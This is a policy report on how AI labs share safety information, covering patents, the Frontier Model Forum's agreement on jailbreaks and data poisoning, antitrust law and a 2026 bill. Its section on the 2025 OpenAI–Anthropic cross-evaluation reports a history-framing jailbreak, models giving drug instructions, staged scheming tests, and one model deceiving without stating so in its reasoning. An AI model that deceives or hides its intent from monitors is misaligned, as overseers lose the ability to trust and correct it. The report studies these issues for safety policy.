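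OpenAI has sought patents on safeguards. PatentVest's list includes a granted patent on removing personal information from text and a pending application for a filter that flags sexual, hateful and violent content. PatentVest links the application to OpenAI's moderation service, and OpenAI had already published a paper on training that service's filter. A rival therefore cannot assume that a method is free to use just because its developer has published it.

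US law usually gives inventors a year after publishing an invention to apply for a patent. That year ended long ago for the 2017 version of RLHF, so nobody can patent it, although someone could still patent a new improvement. For deliberative alignment, the year ended only in December 2025. Applications normally stay confidential for about 18 months, so one that OpenAI filed just before the deadline might not become public until mid-2027.

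OpenAI pledges in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents only defensively. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) dates the pledge to 11 October 2024. The pledge does not protect anyone who sues or threatens OpenAI, helps others to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

The last exception is so broad that it might cover a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers. The law firm MBHB made a similar criticism of the pledge in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024). A firm deciding whether to build a product around one of OpenAI's patented safeguards would be safer with a written licence.

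Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, doubted that OpenAI's patent pledge had legal force. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh noted that OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. Even a binding pledge would therefore not give rivals access to an unpublished training recipe.

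## Agreements between labs to share safety information

A rival can still get an unpublished method if its owner agrees to share it. Labs have announced few agreements to share safety information, and those mainly cover dangers and test results. The best documented are the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025, an exchange of safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, and their joint statement on cryptography in December 2026.

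### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to create secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about AI risks. It later spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections of an agreement with its members' experts and lawyers. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed. The agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and it covers three kinds of information:

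- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a group of hackers or the technical traces they leave.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

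Sharing between members of the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the information, all related to safety or security. For example, if Meta found a prompt that gets several firms' models to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it could choose to share the prompt with the other members. OpenAI could then test its own models with the prompt or train a filter to catch it. OpenAI could not use Meta's warning to advertise that a competitor's model had failed, because advertising is not a permitted use.

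The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know how soon a member should pass on a new jailbreak, or whether a member that only receives warnings can stay in the scheme. The Forum has also not announced any penalty for misusing a rival's information. The main deterrent may be that other members would stop sharing with a firm that broke the rules.

The third category carries its own risk, because a lab that warns others about a dangerous new ability also reveals that the ability is achievable, and perhaps that the lab is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing rivals' capabilities made a disaster more likely. A warning about a jailbreak reveals much less about which lab is ahead.

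### What members have exchanged

Before the agreement, the Forum had already briefed researchers at member firms on jailbreaks published by Anthropic and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. Early warning of a jailbreak would have given the other firms time to prepare, but the Forum did not say whether its briefings came before publication. Since Anthropic and OpenAI published the material anyway, the briefings are weak evidence that the Forum shares information that labs would otherwise keep private.

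The first year of the agreement provides better evidence. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". No responsible lab would publish a collection of working jailbreaks, and such a collection closely resembles the crash data that makers of autonomous vehicles refuse to share.

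AI labs may be more willing to share safety information because they have a stake in one another's safety, and because an agreement lets them settle the legal questions once instead of for each exchange. Economic models predict more sharing under both conditions.

However, the Forum did not disclose how many items members had shared, which firms had contributed or how long warnings typically took to arrive. Its May 2026 brief added that the information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any. This account would be accurate whether six firms had each sent a single file or had exchanged warnings every day.

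It is also unclear how much members use the Forum in an emergency. When Amazon found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, it told Anthropic and then the US government. Both firms belong to the Forum, but it isn't publicly known whether other members received a warning through it. The nine permitted uses do not include reporting a rival's weakness to a government, but they presumably restrict only information received through the Forum, not a jailbreak that Amazon found itself.

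### Whether the agreement covers remedies

All three categories describe problems, so a firm that has invented a better way to train models against jailbreaks has no obvious category to share it under. The permitted uses do concern remedies, but they cover what a recipient may do after learning of a problem, such as using the shared information to generate training examples that correct a known safety gap.

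A firm that receives a large collection of jailbreaks also receives part of the remedy, because it can use them to train a filter. It still lacks other things a good filter needs, such as examples of harmless requests that resemble attacks and a way to avoid blocking those requests.

The Forum's phrase "enhanced safety protocols" suggests that members have shared some remedies too, though a protocol could equally be a training method or a procedure for deciding who at a company handles a new threat. The clearest sign that the agreement spreads more than warnings is that the Forum has also used it to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and datasets for testing the responses. A biologist and a terrorist might ask the same question about a virus, so shared guidance could save each firm a good deal of work.

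The Forum has not described any case of one lab telling another how to implement a safety technique. The agreement is therefore consistent with the evidence that labs keep commercially valuable methods to themselves.

### What exclusive partners accepted

Microsoft signed the agreement while its licence to OpenAI's technology was still exclusive. That licence therefore did not stop OpenAI from agreeing to warn Google or Anthropic about a jailbreak. Amazon and Google signed too, although FTC staff had found that multiple cloud partnerships restricted what a lab could share with other companies. The providers evidently accept that their partners will share some security information with rivals.

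Agreements to share warnings about jailbreaks are weaker evidence about whether labs can share training methods. Few firms would pay for an exclusive right to a list of jailbreaks, which lose most of their value once they are fixed. A cloud partner that lets a lab share warnings might still object if the lab offered a rival the method that makes its models resist jailbreaks.

### Firms outside the Forum

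In May 2026 the Forum listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI), Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba or any of the smaller developers that train their own models.

How much a firm outside the agreement loses depends on how it gets its models. A start-up that buys access to Claude benefits if Anthropic uses a shared warning about a jailbreak to improve Claude's safeguards. A start-up that trains its own model doesn't get this benefit, and may have too few security staff to find the jailbreak itself. Attackers who can no longer use the jailbreak on members' models may then try it on the start-up's model.

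Limiting membership reduces the number of places from which a collection of jailbreaks could leak. But this risk is a better reason to require good security from new participants than to exclude companies for being small. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also wants to develop tools that the wider industry can use but that are too sensitive to publish. Smaller developers might benefit from those tools before they are allowed to see the warnings that members share.

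### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs published their results on 27 August (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI and Anthropic did not need each other's weights or training methods to test each other's models. OpenAI sent its requests to Claude through a public API. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, because a filter that blocked a test question would have hidden how the model itself responded. The results therefore measure safety training, not the full protection that customers had at the time.

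| OpenAI's test | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Hide a password in the model's instructions, then try to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | Ask 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual accuracy | Ask factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 refused far fewer but made more errors |
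| Scheming | Run 13 staged tasks that tempt a model to cheat or lie, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; almost no difference between the two firms |

OpenAI's staff checked many of the apparent jailbreak failures by hand and concluded that the automatic grader had caused most of the gap between the labs' scores. The grader tended to mark a polite redirection as a failure and a blunt refusal as a success. But the check also confirmed a real weakness, specific enough for Anthropic to act on. The Claude models sometimes answered a harmful question if the user asked how people had done such things in the past, a trick that o3 resisted better.

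Another result could help anyone who monitors models for deception. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this openly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often behaved deceptively without using such language, which made its reasoning harder to interpret. OpenAI based this on examples from highly artificial situations, so the result supports more research but not a general comparison of the two models.

OpenAI had also designed several of the tests around weaknesses in its own models. For instance, it developed most of the scheming tasks against its smaller reasoning models. A model from another lab might pass these tests and still fail in ways that OpenAI had not thought to look for. Labs therefore have good reason to swap tests, although the results are a poor basis for ranking the labs.

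The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models appeared to be seriously misaligned.

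### What changed afterwards

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, was much better at resisting misuse and less prone to flattery. It credited part of the improvement to a new training technique called Safe Completions. It did not attribute any particular change to Anthropic's findings, which it said generally matched its existing research priorities. The tests may have confirmed those priorities without changing what OpenAI did.

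Less is known about Anthropic's response. OpenAI had recommended that Anthropic pay attention to how often Claude refused factual questions, but it is not established whether Anthropic changed Claude because of the exercise. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic's stated aim was to help alignment evaluation mature and to "establish production-ready best practices".

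The labs shared more about how their models behaved than about how to improve that behaviour. Each learned where its models failed the other's tests, and OpenAI included many of its test prompts in its report. Neither lab had to explain how it trained its models. But OpenAI found some of Anthropic's more unusual tests valuable, such as those on whistleblowing, so the exchange may have spread ideas about what to test.

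OpenAI wrote that better shared testing software would make "future iterations" easier, but the two labs do not appear to have published a second joint evaluation. More than a year later, both sell much more capable models, so the 2025 results are mainly of historical interest. Independent evaluators such as METR have taken over some of the work.

A lab can test a rival's public model without an agreement, and free tools such as Petri now make this easier. To test the model with safeguards relaxed, it needs the rival's permission, which the rival may later withdraw. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the joint tests in a dispute over terms of use. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which was exclusive at the time, did not prevent the tests.

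### Keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update cannot simply correct them, and users have to move to different methods. The firms wrote that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are not affected, and that they saw no immediate threat to the public.

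Both firms reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The firms coordinated to withhold security findings. They did not offer each other, or anyone else, a technique for making AI safe. The new safeguards might be one, but the statement does not explain how they work, and every developer whose models become good enough at mathematics will need something similar. The statement also does not mention the Frontier Model Forum, although a model that can find such weaknesses seems to fit the Forum's third category.

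The secrecy seems intended to prevent misuse rather than to protect a commercial advantage. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that did not affect any system in use. Anthropic publishes this kind of research when it endangers nobody and withholds it when it might, as a lab worried about misuse should. If Anthropic had wanted to hide its models' mathematical ability, it would have had as much reason to withhold the July results.

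### The government's request to pause

The firms' statement does not mention a pause in research, but other accounts do. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency. One of the two people said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported the request but described it as unclear whether every lab had complied.

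Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering further restrictions. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and ask to see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. If they were, American labs would have to seek exemptions for foreign employees or exclude them from the work. Knowledge would also pass from each lab to the government more easily than between labs.

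Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, supports care in disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. If legitimate researchers stop, defenders learn less about which systems are weak, while other countries can keep looking for weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the argument in their statement.

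The strongest reason for a pause is that China cannot steal discoveries the labs have not made. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. This reason is persuasive only if China could not soon make the same discoveries itself. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up most of the time American labs have to find weaknesses first.

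The two labs made such discoveries separately, which also supports Goldwasser, although the statement does not establish whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third lab could probably find them too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Altman's view on disclosure is compatible with Goldwasser's on research, since restricting who sees a finding does not require the researchers to stop looking for others.

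### Comparing the three

| | Forum agreement | Joint evaluation | Cryptography statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firms share | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities; some guidance and test data | Test results and examples | The existence of weaknesses, but not the methods for finding them |
| Who receives it | Six member firms | The other lab and the public | The government; the public gets only an outline |
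| How fast | Not published | Within months | The government "promptly", according to the firms; the public in December 2026 |
| Can an outsider verify it? | No | Partly | Only that the government also referred to the discoveries |

The joint evaluation is the easiest of the three to check because both labs tested public models and published examples. In 2025 an outside researcher could have rerun many of OpenAI's prompts, though not with the same safeguards relaxed. The evaluation also involved the least sensitive information. Outsiders can confirm less when the information is more dangerous, so a lack of public evidence about the Forum does not show that its members share little.

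### A useful channel, a club or publicity

The case for private bodies such as the Forum is that some information, like a new jailbreak, should reach every frontier lab and nobody else. A lab's lawyers may also approve a private exchange more readily than a paper that embarrasses the company. The jailbreak repositories suggest that members do share material through the Forum that they would not publish.

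Critics could reply that the members gain an advantage over smaller competitors and a reputation for cooperation while giving up little. Every public account of the agreement's success comes from the Forum, which its members fund. The Forum argues that sharing information through it should not trigger a duty to report an incident to regulators. This rule would protect candour, since a firm that expects a penalty will share less, but it would also suit companies that prefer to keep their failures from regulators.

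The joint evaluation is harder to dismiss as publicity because both labs published results that made their own models look bad. The Forum has published nothing comparable. Its members probably make their models safer by exchanging jailbreaks, but there is too little evidence to judge by how much, and firms outside the Forum don't benefit.

The Forum could settle much of this without revealing anything dangerous. It could publish how many warnings members sent each year, how many members sent at least one, how long they typically took to share a problem after discovering it, and how many warnings led another firm to fix something. An outside auditor could check those figures against the members' records under a confidentiality agreement.

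## What antitrust law allows, and whether it deters sharing

The Frontier Model Forum and its members' lawyers needed about a year to settle how six competing firms could exchange warnings about jailbreaks. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do together, and labs often cite it to explain why they don't share more. This explanation is more convincing for some kinds of sharing than for others, because the legal risk varies greatly.

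### How US law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms "in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a lab that acts alone, for example by publishing a method, delaying its own model or copying a technique from a rival's paper. But courts can infer an agreement from emails, meetings or public statements, even if nobody signed a contract.

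Courts usually apply one of two standards, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). A *per se violation*, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, is illegal whatever its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The plaintiff first has to show harm. The firms can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

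Customers and rivals can bring antitrust suits, as can the government, and a private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the loss. A lab therefore faces legal risk even if the two federal enforcers, the Justice Department and the FTC, approve of its conduct.

Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, and the risk depends mainly on what the firms exchange. Sharing current prices, customers' terms or launch dates makes it easier for competitors to coordinate, particularly in a market with few firms, but a jailbreak reveals little about how a rival plans to compete.

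### Why public safety is a weak defence

Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, not by whether it is sensible overall. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

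In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber had asked whether labs that agree to slow or coordinate releases for safety need special protection. One expert replied that the engineers' case arguably prevents enforcers from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The expert also warned that if enforcers accepted safety as a justification, other industries would ask them to accept other social goals.

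A lab can still cite safety in its defence if it can show that customers get a better product. This should be easy for a technique that makes a model more reliable. It is harder for a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, because most of the people it protects are not the lab's customers. An agreement to hold back a model is the hardest to defend, because the labs would have to argue that customers benefit from less choice.

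Courts also have reason to be suspicious of safety arguments. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and recruited people to join a standards association and vote against approving it. The maker of the plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected political lobbying. A group of AI labs could similarly write a safety standard that only their own filters meet.

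### Four examples

The table applies these rules to four things labs might do. A court would look at the details of each agreement, so the risk levels are only a guide.

| Example | Likely standard | Risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a rival of a flaw | Rule of reason | Low | Adding prices, customer lists or launch plans |
| Publishing a safeguard jointly | Rule of reason | Low | Promising not to build a better one |
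| Cross-licensing techniques but excluding a third firm | Usually rule of reason | Moderate | The excluded firm cannot compete without them |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly per se | High | Having no joint project that requires the delay |

When one lab warns a rival about a flaw, it helps the rival fix its product and leaves both firms free to compete. The exchange would be more troubling under antitrust law if the labs also discussed when each would release the fix, or agreed to hide a flaw from customers who might switch to another supplier.

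If two labs publish a safeguard they developed together, firms outside the project can use it too. The antitrust risk comes from any further promises the labs make to each other, as in the American carmakers' case.

The Justice Department and the FTC consider cross-licensing often good for competition, and their guidelines on licensing intellectual property, last revised in 2017, do not normally require firms to open these arrangements to everyone. Excluding a competitor is unlikely to harm competition unless that competitor cannot compete effectively without the technology and the members together have market power. Both conditions might be met if hospitals would buy only models with a certain safeguard, and the largest labs controlled that safeguard and kept it from a start-up. The labs could reduce the risk by leaving each member free to license its own techniques to anyone. If they agree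 to refuse the start-up, they have in effect given each other an exclusive licence, and a court might treat the agreement as a boycott.

An agreement to *delay a release* carries the most legal risk of the four because it restricts output, which is one of the main things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. The agreement's purpose may affect which standard a court applies. Suppose two labs spend four weeks testing each other's unreleased models and promise not to launch until the tests are finished. They could argue that the promise is a necessary part of a useful joint project, so a court should apply the rule of reason. Labs that only promised to wait six months could not make that argument, because they would have no joint project.

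Felstead found an example of the problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it could hardly assist another lab without that lab's consent. Once the two worked out the details, they might have an illegal agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the promise takes effect that this may never happen.

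Labs can avoid much of the antitrust risk by acting separately. Each could adopt its own rule for when a model is too dangerous to release, or follow a legal requirement that applies to all of them. Several labs reportedly paused their cryptography research in autumn 2026 because a government agency asked them to. If each lab responded to the agency without discussing the pause with the others, an agreement between them would be hard to prove.

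### The European position

European law has a similar prohibition but a more explicit exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that aim to restrict competition or have that effect. Such an agreement is still lawful if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and does not eliminate competition. The firms have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets all these conditions, and prove it if challenged.

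Hua and Belfield (2021) compared proposals for cooperation between AI developers with these rules in *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*. They concluded that some proposals, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, could conflict with European law, but that careful design could reduce the conflict. For instance, a lab could share only the information a safety project needs and withhold its commercial plans.

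The exception may not help much with protections that mainly benefit outsiders. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines allow some benefits to society as a whole to count in favour of a sustainability agreement, but only if the product's buyers largely overlap with the people who benefit. Labs could argue that most people who would be protected from a biological attack also use AI. It is uncertain whether the Commission would accept this argument, because it wrote the guidelines with environmental agreements in mind.

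A European case about diesel cars shows where cooperation on a protective technology becomes illegal. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had discussed the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust, and had agreed not to compete by cleaning the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as standardising the tank's filler neck and developing dosing software. By the same reasoning, AI labs in Europe could probably develop a safety filter together, but could not agree not to offer a better one.

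### Protection that already exists

American labs that want more certainty already have several options. One is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the firms notify the government of their project, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Felstead points out that the act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a well-drafted safety project could qualify. However, the act does not cover agreements that restrict output, such as a joint pause.

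Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026) argues that the act is of little use in fast-moving AI research, because researchers who find a flaw rarely have time to draw up a formal contract. The article's writers are not neutral, having developed a legislative proposal on this subject through the Law Reform Institute in 2025. The institute later advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill and endorsed it. Their objection is persuasive for an urgent exchange between two labs that have never worked together. It is weaker for labs that can plan ahead, since they could register one long-term project and exchange information quickly within it.

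Firms can also ask the enforcers for advice. The Justice Department issues business review letters saying whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC gives advisory opinions. Both can take months, and neither stops a customer or a state from suing. A letter would still be useful for a permanent arrangement such as the Forum's, because the department could review the arrangement's rules once instead of reviewing each warning.

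Until December 2024, labs could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the two agencies published in 2000. The agencies withdrew them because, they said, the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

The loss of the guidelines increased uncertainty, but it may have affected frontier labs less than it seems. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. The general one applied only to firms with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent, which would probably have excluded a project involving several of the largest labs. Another covered research projects if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work. A project between two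 labs might have met that condition, but one involving all six members of the Forum perhaps would not have.

The agencies have since asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines. Several organisations, including the research institute RAND, responded by asking for guidance on AI security. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued no such guidance by early August 2026, and most of the Chamber's experts still favoured it in November. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than one might think from the debate.

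### The case of distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may show whether antitrust concerns change what labs do. Chinese firms have distilled American models, often gaining access by deception. This affects safety because the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evidence of large distillation campaigns. A lab that looks only at its own traffic may miss much of a campaign spread over several companies. By comparing records, labs could see that the same network was sending similar requests to all of them. Just Security cites a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, whose list of useful information includes signs of suspicious accounts, where requests came from, and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two labs can check whether they received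 the same prompt without revealing its text.

In April 2026, news reports said the American labs were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. But in June the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress that antitrust law had forced members to be conservative even when discussing how to identify distillation. He said members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

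Both accounts can be true, because members may have exchanged signs of an attack without discussing how to respond. Antitrust law gives them a reason to avoid that discussion. A lab that hears from another that an account looks suspicious can decide for itself what to do. But if all the labs agree to block the account, they are jointly refusing a customer that might turn out to be a legitimate start-up hoping to compete with them.

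Rivalry alone does not explain well why American labs, on Meserole's account, did not discuss countermeasures to Chinese copying. They all lose from the copying, and a lab that blocks a distiller on its own may simply send it to a competitor, so they had a shared commercial interest in discussing the problem. Meserole had an interest in stressing the legal obstacle because the Forum's members would benefit from legal protection, but as the Forum's director, Meserole was also in a position to know what they had discussed.

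Meserole also estimated that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped to reduce the lead to between four and six months. Sharing might not restore the earlier lead, because Chinese labs have also improved their own research. Antitrust law is also only one obstacle, since an attacker can open new accounts faster than several companies can agree to close the old ones.

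Just Security describes a more ambitious response. Labs could limit new models to trusted customers for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos, to delay copying by Chinese firms. This would work only if every lab with a comparable model did the same, because access to any one of them might be enough. A court could see such a plan as an agreement to restrict output, even if the labs had good reasons for it. Labs therefore have much more reason to fear liability here than when they simply warn each other about a jailbreak.

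### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect both kinds of cooperation. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks that firms could work on together:

- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it seriously threatens national security;
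- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with offensive cyber weapons;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the risks above;
- weak protection against unauthorised access that could lead to one of these risks or benefit one of the four countries.

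Under the bill, firms could exchange information or assistance about these risks in good faith. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, so a lab could give a rival the code for a jailbreak filter and send an engineer to explain it. The bill would therefore protect sharing know-how and fixes, which the Forum's published categories do not clearly cover.

The exemption applies only if the exchange is for security, apart from an "insubstantial" part. The recipient must use what it receives for security and have internal controls that limit other uses. These conditions would suit a filter for questions about biological weapons, but they fit RLHF poorly because RLHF also makes models more helpful. Ordinary antitrust law might still allow the exchange, but the labs could not count on the exemption for the techniques that competitors most want.

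The second protection covers agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Before acting, the firms would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The department would keep the notice confidential, so customers might not know that rival labs had agreed to hold back a model.

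Labs could use this protection for more than distillation. An executive order asks but does not require them to give the government 30 days to examine new frontier models before release. If several labs were willing to allow 90 days but feared losing customers to rivals that released sooner, the bill would let them agree to wait together.

If someone sued, the firms would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. The bill would give them a defence in court, but might not spare them the cost of a lawsuit. The Justice Department could also ask a judge to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the overall risk, even if the firms meant well. For example, labs could increase the risk by delaying a model that defenders urgently needed to find flaws in software.

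The one-purpose test may not satisfy cautious lawyers or critics. Almost any delay saves a lab some money or protects its market position, and a company's lawyers might fear that a court would treat that benefit as a second purpose. Critics might doubt that a court could ever discover a lab's real motives.

Neither version of the bill appears to have made progress. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), lists only the bill's introduction in the Senate, and its entry for the House version lists only introduction there. Supporters also tried to add an antitrust exemption to larger bills. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta, who sponsored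 the House version, proposed an exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. His amendment refers to exchanging information to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill also expressly protects the agreement to delay.

A separate proposal does not address antitrust. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill under which the government would issue guidance on distillation and bring companies together to discuss cyber defence. The guidance might help labs recognise an attack, but it would not by itself protect them from a lawsuit over a joint response.

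### The cybersecurity law of 2015

The July bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before that law, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. In April 2014 the agencies issued a statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement could not bind private plaintiffs, and 20 months later Congress passed the 2015 act, which included an antitrust exemption.

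| | 2015 law | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| What firms may share | Signs of cyber threats, defensive measures and related help | Information and help on six AI risks |
| Joint delays | Not covered | Covered, after notice to the Justice Department |
| Who must prove the purpose | No express rule | The firm that claims the exemption |
| Exchanges it expressly does not permit | Prices, costs, customer lists and plans for future competition | Prices and costs |

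As the last row shows, the 2015 law expressly gives no permission to exchange customer lists or competitive plans, but the 2026 bill leaves both out of its list of forbidden exchanges. The reason is practical. Labs cannot easily fight distillation without discussing particular accounts, and cannot coordinate a delay without revealing when they had planned to release their models. But this information would also be the most useful to a cartel. The bill's bans on price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts expressly apply only to its protection for sharing, not to its protection for delays, so the requirement that a delay have no other purpose would have to prevent such abuses.

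Senator Schiff's office claims in its summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that current law has no equivalent protection for sharing information about AI threats. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 law already covers relevant research, but recommends a clearer exemption. Whether the 2015 law applies probably depends on the threat, since stolen weights or a break-in at a lab look like ordinary cybersecurity problems and a model that deceives its users does not.

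The 2015 law is also less reliable than its supporters suggest, because in February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September, Cybersecurity Dive reported. ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency, and that a draft House bill on AI would extend the law through fiscal year 2035. A lab that wanted to rely on the law after September would first need to check that it was still in force.

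Supporters call the law a success but have not published a measure of how much it increased sharing between companies. The Just Security article concedes that the law may not have changed much about what was legal, and argues that it mainly gave firms certainty. This is plausible because lawyers can approve an exchange faster if a statute expressly permits it.

### The evidence that antitrust deters labs

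The argument that antitrust law deters sharing is strongest for individual researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may want to call a colleague at a rival lab right away. In-house lawyers would have to study the facts before allowing the call, and by then the researcher may have moved on to other work. Just Security quotes the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 prediction that without guidance, lawyers are "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". It adds that lab employees often give the same explanation off the record.

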